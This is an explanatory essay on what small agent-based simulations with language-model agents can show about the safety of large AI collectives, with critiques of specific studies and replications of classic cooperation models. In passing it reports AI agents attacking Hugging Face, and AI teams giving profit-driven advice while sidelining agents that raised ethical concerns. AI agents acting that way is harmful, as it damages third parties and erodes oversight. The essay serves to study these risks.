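# What small agent-based simulations can and cannot show about the safety of large AI collectives

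## What are these simulations, and why are they used to study AI safety?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of individual agents and their interactions, used to study how the group behaves. Social scientists have built such models since the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Ecologists, epidemiologists and economists use them too. In recent years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the agents. Some of these researchers work on AI safety and study AI collectives, which are populations of AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared work or a shared environment. They run a few dozen agents in a controlled setting and draw conclusions about much larger populations, but it is far from clear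 when those conclusions are justified.

### A model with ten agents

A simple simulation might have ten agents. At each step, the program picks two at random, and each chooses the letter A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each agent then sees what its partner chose and remembers it, keeping only its three latest meetings in memory. An agent chooses the letter its partners chose more often in those meetings, and tosses a coin if the letters are tied or it has no memories yet. For example, an agent whose last three partners chose A, B and A will choose A.

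The instruction for choosing a letter is the agent's *rule*. The *parameters* are the numbers that the modeller fixes in advance, which here are the memory length (three), the number of available letters (two) and the *population size* N (10). A *run* is one complete execution of the simulation, which here starts from empty memories. A random-number generator produces the pairings and coin tosses in a run, starting from a number called the *seed*. The modeller can reproduce a run by reusing its seed, or get new pairings by changing it. The *group-level outcome* is whatever the modeller measures about the population as a whole, such as whether all ten agents settle on one letter, which letter it is, and how many meetings they need.

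In this model, the agents eventually settle on one letter. Once every agent's memory leans towards A, each further meeting only adds another A, so the agreement is permanent. The agents only copy their recent partners, and no rule requires them to agree. Luck in the early meetings determines which letter wins. The rule treats A and B alike, so over many seeds each should win about half the runs. We can therefore conclude very little from a single run. Even five runs that all end on the same letter are weak evidence of a built-in preference, since chance alone would produce such a streak one time in sixteen.

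### Three kinds of simulated agent

Modellers can run the same game with different kinds of agent. In the older tradition, they write the agent's rule by hand, as above. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes most such agents as following simple "if-then" statements, which many social scientists found too crude a picture of people. But anyone can read a hand-written rule, and an ordinary computer can run it thousands of times.

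In a language-model agent, a large language model replaces that rule. At each meeting, the program sends the model a prompt containing the rules of the game and the agent's recent history, then reads the chosen letter from the reply. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a fuller version of the ten-agent game built with such agents. Its populations usually had 24 agents, which chose among ten letters and remembered five meetings. Each partner gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention the wider population. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and populations of every model arrived at a shared letter. A hand-written model of the same game produced a similar curve of rising agreement.

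The results for the hand-written model are averages over 10,000 runs, and those for the language-model populations are averages over 40. Cost is the usual reason for such differences. Simulating 17 agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model, according to *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026). In the experiments of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of three and five agents talked for 200 rounds, while groups of ten talked for only 30, with two runs per model, because the larger groups were much more expensive.

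Researchers can avoid most of this expense by using a surrogate, a statistical model fitted to a language model's choices and run in its place. For the ten-agent game, the surrogate could be a short table. An agent that remembers up to three letters in order has only 15 possible memory states: one empty, two with a single letter, four with two letters and eight with three. A researcher could present each state to the language model 200 times, record how often it answers A, and draw every later choice from those 15 frequencies. After these 3,000 calls, the researcher could simulate a population of any size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes a general form of this method, which uses a few hundred to a few thousand queries and then simulates a society on a laptop. However, the table leaves out everything the researcher did not think to record, such as an agent's reaction to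 an unusual message.

A simulation can also combine several kinds of agent. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled the market for AI benchmarks in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The AI companies, funders and regulator either followed hand-written rules or consulted a language model, while the consumers always followed rules. The researchers used the rule-based version for statistics, because they could run it with many random seeds, and the language-model version mainly to read the reasoning behind each decision.

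### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the program matches the model's description. Suppose a coding error stores the first agent's letter in the second agent's memory before the second agent has chosen. The ten agents would still reach agreement, probably sooner than they should, and the resulting graph would look reasonable. To find the error, someone has to inspect the code or run it on a case with a known answer. Language models require more checks because they may misread the rules or favour whichever option is listed first. Ashery and colleagues tested their models on the rules of the game and shuffled the order of the letters in every prompt.

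Validation is checking that the model matches the target system, the real collective that the researcher wants to learn about, in the respects that matter for the study's purpose. Suppose the ten agents stand for a thousand purchasing agents at different firms, which must settle on one of two message formats. The model could be wrong even if the program has no bugs. The purchasing agents might read a common bulletin board instead of meeting in pairs, remember every meeting, or find one format cheaper than the other. Inspecting the code would not reveal these differences.

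How closely a simulation must match the real system depends on the question. Larooij and Törnberg use a standard from the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent: a model's output should be accurate enough for its intended purpose, under the conditions its builder intends it for. The ten-agent game may be accurate enough to show that agents can agree without a coordinator. To estimate how many days the thousand purchasing agents will take to agree, a modeller would need realistic figures for how often they meet and how much they remember.

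### Why safety researchers simulate groups

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) objects that this practice continues even though the systems will soon interact with each other. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi et al., 2026) points out that testing models individually made sense while the typical product was a single model answering a single question. It makes less sense for agents that plan, keep memories, use tools and read each other's output. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli et al., 2026) argues that researchers cannot simply borrow the older theory of learning agents, because it mostly concerns agents that start with no prior knowledge, whereas language models have acquired a lot of social knowledge from their training.

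Testing one agent is not enough, because a group can behave differently from its members, as the letter game shows. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory to choose 10,000 times. It chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. By the third meeting the share of M had risen to about 56%, because the model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Further meetings strengthened the bias towards M, and the populations came to favour M as their convention.

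In a sense, the single agent already had the bias, and a tester who had tried those exact histories would have found it. But it is hard to know which histories to try. Ten agents can form 45 different pairs, so there are 45<sup>10</sup> ways to pair them over ten meetings, or about 34 million billion, even without counting the letters they might choose. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for simulation for this reason. An agent's behavior depends on the messages and events it has accumulated, and nobody can write out all the possibilities as test prompts, but a simulation generates the ones that interaction actually produces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that evaluators should assemble the agents as they will be deployed and test the whole system over many rounds, since agents that each pass a safety test can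 still fail together.

Sometimes a group goes wrong even though no member has a hidden quirk. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on, and the ten come home with the only catch. The next time, fewer captains will turn back. This is a parable and supplies no data, but interviewing any one captain would miss the problem, which lies in the incentives they all face.

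Outside researchers rarely get to study real collectives directly. After agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR sent a small team to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team had six days on OpenAI's premises, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. Even complete records would make it hard to separate causes because, as Pierucci and colleagues argue, behavior in a deployed population reflects a mix of the platform's design, the variety of models on it, human interference and timing. In a simulation, the experimenter can shorten the agents' memories, leave everything else unchanged and run it again. Pierucci and colleagues similarly manipulated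 the visible likes and the order of posts in a miniature social network to learn which makes agents herd.

Provoking a harmful group dynamic on a live network in order to study it would also be dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, describes the lack of realistic and reproducible test environments as the bottleneck for empirical work on the safety of interacting agents. It calls for environments that can hold a realistic number of agents while containing dangerous behaviour.

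By 2024, proponents of society-scale experiments had argued that AI changes society in two steps. First, someone builds agents with certain properties and puts them in certain positions. Then those agents interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had concentrated on the first step. Proponents argued that simulating large populations of agents would let researchers compare governance structures, audits and negotiation procedures before anyone relied on them, and would reveal dynamics that simplified game-theoretic models omit. Researchers could also run these experiments with the same AI agents that cause the concern.

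The same proponents acknowledged that the argument loses most of its force if a single AI system soon outgrows all the others, or if sufficiently intelligent agents learn to avoid conflict without help. Their biggest practical worry was that results from short, simple experiments would not carry over to the real world, which is more complicated and plays out over longer periods. They accepted that some of the assumptions needed to generalize from these experiments might stay untestable. They expected added detail to bring a simulation closer to the real system on average, but that expectation deserves more doubt than they gave it. In the history that Larooij and Törnberg recount, adding detail to agent-based models introduced more assumptions than anyone could check against data, and a model with enough adjustable parts can match nearly anything.

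### Simulating people and simulating AI collectives

Much of the published work with language-model agents instead uses them as stand-ins for people, to predict how a population might vote, shop or spread a rumour. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) covers only this use, as does the review by Larooij and Törnberg, which included 35 studies and excluded any that did not try to simulate human behaviour realistically. The standing objection is that the agents do not resemble people closely enough. Language models tend to reproduce only a narrow, typical part of the range of human behaviour, as *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes, and they often reduce social groups to stereotypes.

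That objection does not apply to a simulation whose subject is AI. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) explains that claims about people require evidence that the agents resemble people, while in a study of AI behaviour a departure from the human pattern is as informative as a match. One of the reviewed studies simulated the online forum Reddit and found that an early like or dislike swayed the language-model agents more than it sways human users. The simulation was therefore an inaccurate model of Reddit's users, but the stronger effect is an interesting finding about AI agents that read one another's posts. Only studies of AI behaviour are at issue here, such as the one by Ashery and colleagues, who state explicitly that their agents are not proxies for human participants.

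Such work has one real advantage over a simulation of people because the agents can run on the same model that companies deploy, so only their surroundings are artificial. Those surroundings still matter a great deal. The experimenter decides who meets whom, what the agents remember, what earns them points and how many of them there are. A surrogate loses part of the advantage because it only approximates the deployed model.

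### How large the experiments are

The most visible difference between experiments and real collectives is the number of agents. *Emergence World* (2026) follows ten agents in each of its simulated worlds. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) works mainly with 50, and checks part of its analysis on populations of 20 to 500. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) covers sizes from 8 to 512, with 20 steps in each run. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* puts the usual limit at a few hundred or a thousand agents. Larger simulations tend to make less use of the language model. For example, the billion simulated people in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) run on a small neural network trained on a language model's answers. *Group size effects and collective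 misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly compared a single agent with a group of one fixed size, which leaves no trend to extrapolate to larger groups.

Real collectives have already outgrown these numbers. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, fifty times the usual population in the letter game. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that answers a famous question about the motion of fluids, together with a formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The company put the effort at 88 hours of work by 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is nearly twenty times the largest population in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*

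## What kinds of claim can a small simulation support?

A small simulation can be good evidence for one claim and almost useless for another, so a reader first needs to know what it is meant to show. The ten-agent letter game shows that a group can agree without a leader, but we could not use any such game to estimate how often 10,000 agents would break into another company's servers.

### Seven purposes of a model

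Specialists in social simulation distinguish seven purposes that a model can serve.

| Purpose | What the model is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipating data that the modeller does not yet know | Forecasts of US elections |
| Explanation | Tracing a possible chain of causes behind something already observed | How temples in Bali coordinate farmers' use of water |
| Description | Recording the important features of one particular case | How staff at a British water company handle a crisis at a pumping station |
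| Theoretical exposition | Working out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, without real data | How much influence extremists gain under different rules of persuasion |
| Illustration | Making an idea clear with a concrete example | Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods |
| Analogy | Offering an informal way to think about something else | Tournaments between computer strategies as a picture of how cooperation evolves |
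| Social learning | Helping a group of people build a shared picture of their situation | Herders and foresters in northern Thailand modelling the land they both use |

A simulation that serves one purpose may not serve another. Schelling's model was a counterexample to the idea that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. But the model contains no data about any real city, so we cannot use it to determine whether strong prejudice caused segregation in Chicago.

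Prediction is the most demanding purpose, and researchers often use the word loosely for anything a model outputs. Strictly, a model predicts if it reliably anticipates some well-defined aspect of data the modeller does not yet know, such as a number or the direction of a trend, accurately enough to be useful. Testing a model on held-back data is not enough, because a modeller who sees a poor fit can adjust the model and try again. Economists reported in 1983 that 37 of 40 econometric models failed completely on new data from the series they were supposed to predict, though many of the models had looked fine on held-back data.

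### Four claims about AI collectives

Most conclusions about AI collectives are one of four kinds of claim: that an outcome can happen, that a particular mechanism causes it, that it happens at a certain rate, or that a particular collective is safe. For the thousand purchasing agents that must settle on a message format, a researcher might claim that the agents can get stuck with the worse format, that short memories cause this, that it happens in a fifth of markets, or that it will not happen in one particular market.

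Each kind of claim needs its own kind of check. An illustration is enough to show that something can happen. A claim about causes is theoretical exposition if it concerns the simulated agents, and explanation if it concerns a real market. Claims about rates or safety are predictions, because they concern what a collective will do in situations that nobody has observed yet.

### Showing that something can happen

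"Agents that are safe alone are safe together" is a claim about every possible group, so a single exception refutes it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, construct one on paper. One agent sends a number, say 7, to its partner and stops. The partner runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, because the sender never runs the program and the receiver never gets a message, but when they are paired, the receiver gets the 7 and runs the program.

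The same construction rules out a perfect list of approved agents, meaning a list on which two agents both appear exactly when they are safe together. A sender of 7 is safe with a receiver that waits for 8, and a sender of 8 is safe with a receiver that waits for 7, so all four belong on the list. But then the sender of 7 and the receiver that waits for 7 are both on the list, although they are unsafe together. A regulator could keep a more cautious list, but it would exclude some agents that would have done no harm.

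The receiver counts as "safe alone" here only because nobody sends it a message during its test. The example shows that passing such a test does not guarantee that an agent will be safe in a group whose members exchange messages. A test of a single agent could still catch the problem, since a tester who sent the receiver every number would find the trigger.

Real language models provide exceptions too. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for consulting advice and came from real cases in which US agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. Teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus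 4.1 gave advice that was better for business than the single agent's but further from Claude's published principles. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's.

Part of that difference arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap on the automated seven-point scale from 2.92 points to 2.27. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic situations a model's good behaviour does not persist when it works in a team, and their evidence supports this well.

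As a second example, Ashery and colleagues found a letter bias in populations of agents, but not in a lone agent with an empty memory. A few dozen agents are enough for such a finding because the claim it refutes was supposed to hold for groups of any size.

### Showing what causes it

Shen and colleagues think the teams gave worse advice because managers split the work into narrow subtasks and the ethical constraints got lost along the way. Agents who raised concerns had their emails ignored, and colleagues dropped these agents from later messages. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts. Transcripts can suggest a cause, but testing it requires changing that cause and keeping everything else the same.

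*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments of this kind. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server A had recovered from an outage, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. For some groups, the researchers added 69 words to the prompt to explain that A might recover. As a control, they gave other groups a reminder of similar length about rules they already had. In one version of the experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of deadlines with no addition, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the explanation. The control shows that the extra length alone had little effect.

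Another test showed that the agents could crowd onto one server. Nine jobs remained, server A had room for six and server B for two, and the agents learned that a request to A had just succeeded. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which the agents also knew that A's recovery would last, all nine jobs went to A. Only six finished, although sending two to B would have finished eight. The researchers suspected that the agents crowded together because they all received the same input, so they gave the agents numbers with no instructions attached, either the same number for the whole group or a different one for each member. Across the experiment, every number appeared equally often in both conditions. With two of the models, different numbers spread the requests out and more jobs finished, even though the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

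That is strong evidence of a cause, for those two models in that game. To explain why a real data centre wasted capacity, a researcher would also have to show that its agents received near-identical inputs and reacted in the same way.

### Estimating how often it happens

Small simulations are much better at showing that a problem can occur than at measuring how often it occurs or how severe it is. When Shen and colleagues switched from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical shortfall in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients and did not change in a task about recommending news. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. These results still support the claim that teams can behave worse, but no single number for how much worse holds across models and tasks. The tasks also deliberately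 pitted profit against ethics, which is a sensible way to look for a problem but tells us little about how often it would come up in ordinary office work.

The rate a simulation measures can even depend on how the software describes the agents' situation to them. The agents in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* stood on a circle and moved after reading where the others were. Every comparable group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents did the reverse under the stronger of two interaction settings. Testing only GPT agents with numerical summaries would have produced a synchronization rate of 100%, which would be of no use to a company whose agents read histograms.

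### Why quiet runs prove little

Safety claims usually rest on something not happening. Surgeons also have to reason this way when they judge the risk of a complication they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend James Hanley's rule. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

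If 30 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 10% per run. If the true chance were 10%, the probability of 30 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, which is just below the usual 5% threshold for ruling it out (the exact bound is 9.5%). Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. An experiment with 12 runs per condition, like that of Ezaki and colleagues, could not rule out a failure rate of one run in five, even if none of them failed.

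This bound applies only to more runs of the same simulation. Suppose each agent independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of N agents does is 1 − 0.9999<sup>N</sup>, which is 0.2% for 20 agents and 63% for 10,000. A researcher who ran the 20-agent version 30 times would have a 94% chance of seeing no disasters, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

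The difference grows if a failure requires a particular combination of agents, such as the sender and receiver of the number 7. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. If each pair independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of being dangerous, the group of 20 would have about a 0.002% chance of containing a dangerous pair, and the group of 10,000 about a 99% chance.

Real agents are not independent. If they copy each other, the same average failure rate can produce rarer but larger outbreaks, which are even easier to miss in a few runs. A monitor might also catch the first failure before it spreads. The calculation is therefore not a forecast for any real collective, but it shows that we should expect a long series of small runs without failures even if the large collective is likely to fail.

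Franco and Gershenson show that, in the worst case, testing cannot settle whether an agent is safe. If an agent's memory holds 20 entries, each either 0 or 1, a tester who can only watch its behavior may need to check more than a million memory states before ruling out a dangerous choice. The proof uses an agent built to hide one bad response among harmless ones, and most agents presumably aren't built this way. Franco and Gershenson conclude that complete verification is impossible, but they do not rule out safe agents. A convincing case for safety needs something besides runs in which nothing harmful happens, such as firm limits on what the agents can do.

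### Agents in the same run are not independent

An experiment with hundreds of agents per run can provide much less information than the same number of independent agents would. Agents that read each other's messages or react to the same events tend to behave alike, so each additional agent adds less information than the one before. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of agents in a run and r is the correlation between two agents in the same run. The correlation is 0 when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 when every agent in a run does the same thing. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information.

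Suppose an experiment runs 12 populations of 256 agents each, and the correlation between agents in the same population is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5, so the 3,072 agents provide about as much information as 116 independent agents. Doubling each population to 512 agents would raise that figure only to 118, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 232. At this correlation, a single run cannot provide more information than ten independent agents, however large it is.

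Agents can also make nearly identical choices. When both servers worked normally and the GPT-6 Luna agents could see recent traffic, Ezaki and colleagues found that all 16 agents in a group first went to server A. The ten it turned away all switched to B, and the eight still without a finished job then all went back to A. The same sequence occurred in all 12 groups. Counting the first round as 192 separate decisions in favour of A would therefore badly overstate the evidence. For their main comparisons, the researchers matched whole groups that shared a random seed, which gave them 12 differences to analyse.

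An agent that remembers the last ten rounds will often repeat itself, so 100 rounds of one run are not 100 independent tests. For most claims about a collective, the sample size is the number of runs.

### The "Lord of the Flies" experiment

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) makes several kinds of claim from one small experiment. Three or four language-model agents controlled requests for a limited resource, such as electricity, and could not communicate with each other. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents formed tribes, as in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, and that more capable models made the system fail more often.

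The main comparison has four agents and a capacity of two units. In each round, every agent either requests one unit or holds back, and the system overloads if three or more agents make a request. Large models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for small models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

For the chance figure, Mori and Johnson assume that each agent requests a unit with probability 2/4, so that average demand equals capacity. This is equivalent to four coin tosses, with 16 equally likely outcomes. Exactly three agents request a unit in four of those outcomes, and all four do in one, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

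Language-model agents can overload a shared resource more often than coin-tossing would, at least for these models and prompts. It is less clear that the agents were bad at the task they had been given. The prompt told them to maximize their own score. They gained a point for requesting the resource when there was room or for holding back when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise.

We can work out what selfish players would do under these rules. Requesting pays off if at most one of the other three agents makes a request, and holding back pays off if all three do. If everyone makes a request with the same probability p, players are indifferent between the two options when

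(1 − p)<sup>3</sup> + 3p(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> = p<sup>3</sup>.

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which overloads the system 57% of the time. The small models overloaded it 53.8% of the time. That is worse than coin-tossing, but slightly better than independent players would do by following the incentives in the prompt.

The runs do not support the claim that larger models are worse. Mori and Johnson admit that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' assigned personalities and the method for adding randomness to their choices. The large-model and small-model runs may have differed in these ways. This is a serious problem because personality had a large effect. In groups of three with a capacity of one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the system 25% of the time, while agents told to be optimistic did so 89% of the time. A different mix of personalities could easily produce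 a gap of 19 percentage points. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for the comparison.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to synchronization, arguing that similar models reason alike and so act together. Positive correlation does make total demand vary more, by the same factor as the design effect, but it cannot account for the 72.5% overload rate. Every overloaded round contains at least three requests, so that rate requires an average of at least 2.175 requests per round, which exceeds the capacity of two whether or not the agents are synchronized. Four independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each made a request 74% of the time.

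Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with the main result. If 72.5% of rounds are overloaded and at least three of the four agents contribute to each overload, the average agent must contribute in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 large-model agents in the four-agent experiments fell into a category whose members contributed in only 21% of rounds on average. Unless the two figures come from different runs, at least one of them is probably wrong.

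The tribes are the weakest part of Mori and Johnson's study. They used a standard algorithm to sort the agents into three clusters, a number they chose themselves, and named the clusters Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. The clusters partly reflect the personalities in the prompts. 73% of the optimists landed in the cluster that made the most requests, and 58% of the risk-averse agents in the one that made the fewest. The significance tests treat 154 agents from 43 runs as independent, although Mori and Johnson warn that they are not. The experiment shows that agents with different instructions behave differently, but not that they recognize fellow members of a group or take sides.

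Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, cites the disputed comparison as a check that coordination failures are not limited to tiny models, but does not mention the confound. Johnson's own experiment used seven agents, running on six small models, with 20 random seeds per condition. Diverse models and learning made overloads more common when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less common when it was above. Four agents sharing a capacity of two are at that boundary, where Johnson's result gives no reason to expect sophistication to make overloads more common.

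## What happened when famous small simulations were rebuilt?

Checking the arithmetic is enough to find some of the problems in Mori and Johnson's paper, but other problems appear only when someone rebuilds a model. In agent-based modelling, *replication* means writing a new implementation of a published model and comparing its results with the original's. It can expose an *artefact*, a result caused by an incidental choice in the design or code rather than by the mechanism the modeller had in mind. Researchers have replicated three well-known models of cooperation. Their agents follow short hand-written rules, so these models should be among the easiest simulations to replicate.

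### A norm that held for a hundred generations

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to study how a group with no central authority could maintain a norm against selfish behaviour. The model has 20 agents, each with two traits. *Boldness* is an agent's willingness to break the norm, and *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes another agent for doing so. Both range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh.

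Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, set out the rules in full. In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect, or break the norm. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the probability that each other agent would see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds that number. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, the program creates a new generation. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it have none, and the rest have one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, apart from occasional random mutations.

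An agent loses points when it punishes another, so it does better by leaving punishment to others. Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. The punished agent again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. In all five new runs, boldness fell, vengefulness rose and the norm held. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

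Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm version of Axelrod's model 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm held in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over longer periods it usually collapsed.

The collapse happens because defection becomes so rare. Suppose every agent is fully vengeful and one has a chance to defect. Each of the others will see the defection with probability S. An agent's reproduction depends on its score relative to the others. Defecting gives the agent 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others, a relative gain of 4. On average, 19S agents will see and punish the defection, which takes 171S points from the defector, while each of the others loses an average of 2S by punishing. The defector's relative loss from punishment is 169S, so defecting improves its relative score only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Boldness comes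 in steps of one seventh, and the available value closest to this threshold is 0, at which agents never defect.

When nobody defects, there is nothing to punish, so vengefulness no longer affects anyone's score. It can then drift up or down by chance, because some agents leave more offspring than others. If it drifts low enough, a single bold mutant can defect without being punished, and its descendants take over. Five short runs are very unlikely to include such a collapse. If one had a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting in any generation, Axelrod's five runs would have had about a 0.5% chance of containing one.

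Other small changes also reversed the result. In the original model, an agent can lose up to 3,078 points in a single round for failing to punish others, although a defection earns only 3. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people rarely get as angry with those who tolerate an offence as with the offender. When they divided the metanorm's penalty and cost by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. It also collapsed when they chose parents by repeatedly picking two agents at random and copying the higher scorer, a method that fits Axelrod's general idea equally well. But raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs, because more frequent defections exposed the agents that failed to punish, which kept vengefulness high.

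Axelrod's condition about favourable starting points does not hold in the long run either. Mutation has some chance, however small, of turning any population into any other in a single step, so the long-run odds are the same wherever the model starts. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online appendix, notes that this would not be true if the mutation rate were zero.

Galan and Izquierdo argue that nothing in the model determines how much real time a generation represents, so we cannot dismiss a million generations as longer than any society keeps the same rules, or say that 100 is the relevant period. They add that the length of run needed also depends on the claim. Showing that punishment prevents a collapse requires a long run, though we hardly need a model to know that punishment can delay one. Experiments with language-model agents also need long runs to support claims about the long term,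 but they are often very short. A run of 20 steps, like those in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, can show how a group starts out, but not whether a safeguard lasts.

Galan and Izquierdo note that Axelrod could not have run these tests on the computers of 1986. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that Galan and Izquierdo's own result also depended on an arbitrary choice. When nobody defects, every agent scores 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0. Every agent then counts as one standard deviation above the average and has two offspring. The program deletes half of the offspring at random to return the population to 20, which makes vengefulness drift much faster. In one example, average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation.

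Mahmoud and colleagues gave each agent one offspring in this special case and changed nothing else. The norm then collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs (13%) of a million generations each, compared with nearly 70% in Galan and Izquierdo's version. Axelrod's rule, read literally, gives each agent two offspring here, but one is closer to the rule's purpose of rewarding agents that do better than others. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a footnote that treating ties differently could change the long-run results significantly.

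Lowering the mutation rate made the norm less stable in some experiments and more stable in others. Galan and Izquierdo found that cutting it from 1% to 0.1% made the norm collapse sooner, but when Mahmoud and colleagues cut it again to 0.01%, the norm survived in every run. In another set of experiments, collapses peaked at a mutation rate of about 0.5%, where the norm collapsed in eight of ten runs. With so few runs, the true collapse rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* that the game theorist Ken Binmore had already called for very large numbers of tests before anyone takes such results seriously.

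Metanorms can still establish a norm among these agents, but how often the norm survives depends on details that Axelrod had no particular reason to care about.

### Cooperation on a grid

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperators could survive in this game without memory or punishment if the players stayed in fixed places on a grid. Some biologists took this as evidence that territory helps cooperation evolve.

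*Robustness and fragility*, a textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), describes a version on an 81-by-81 grid. Each cell holds one agent, which plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a defector earns 1.85 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. All agents then update simultaneously, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. From most starting positions, the share of cooperators ends up fluctuating around 32%.

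Simultaneous updating is crucial. On a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.85 = 5.55 points. Each cooperator on the border has five and also plays against itself, so it earns 6. Every defector at the border therefore copies a cooperator. If they all switch at once, the border moves one row into the defectors' side and stays straight, so the same thing happens at the next step.

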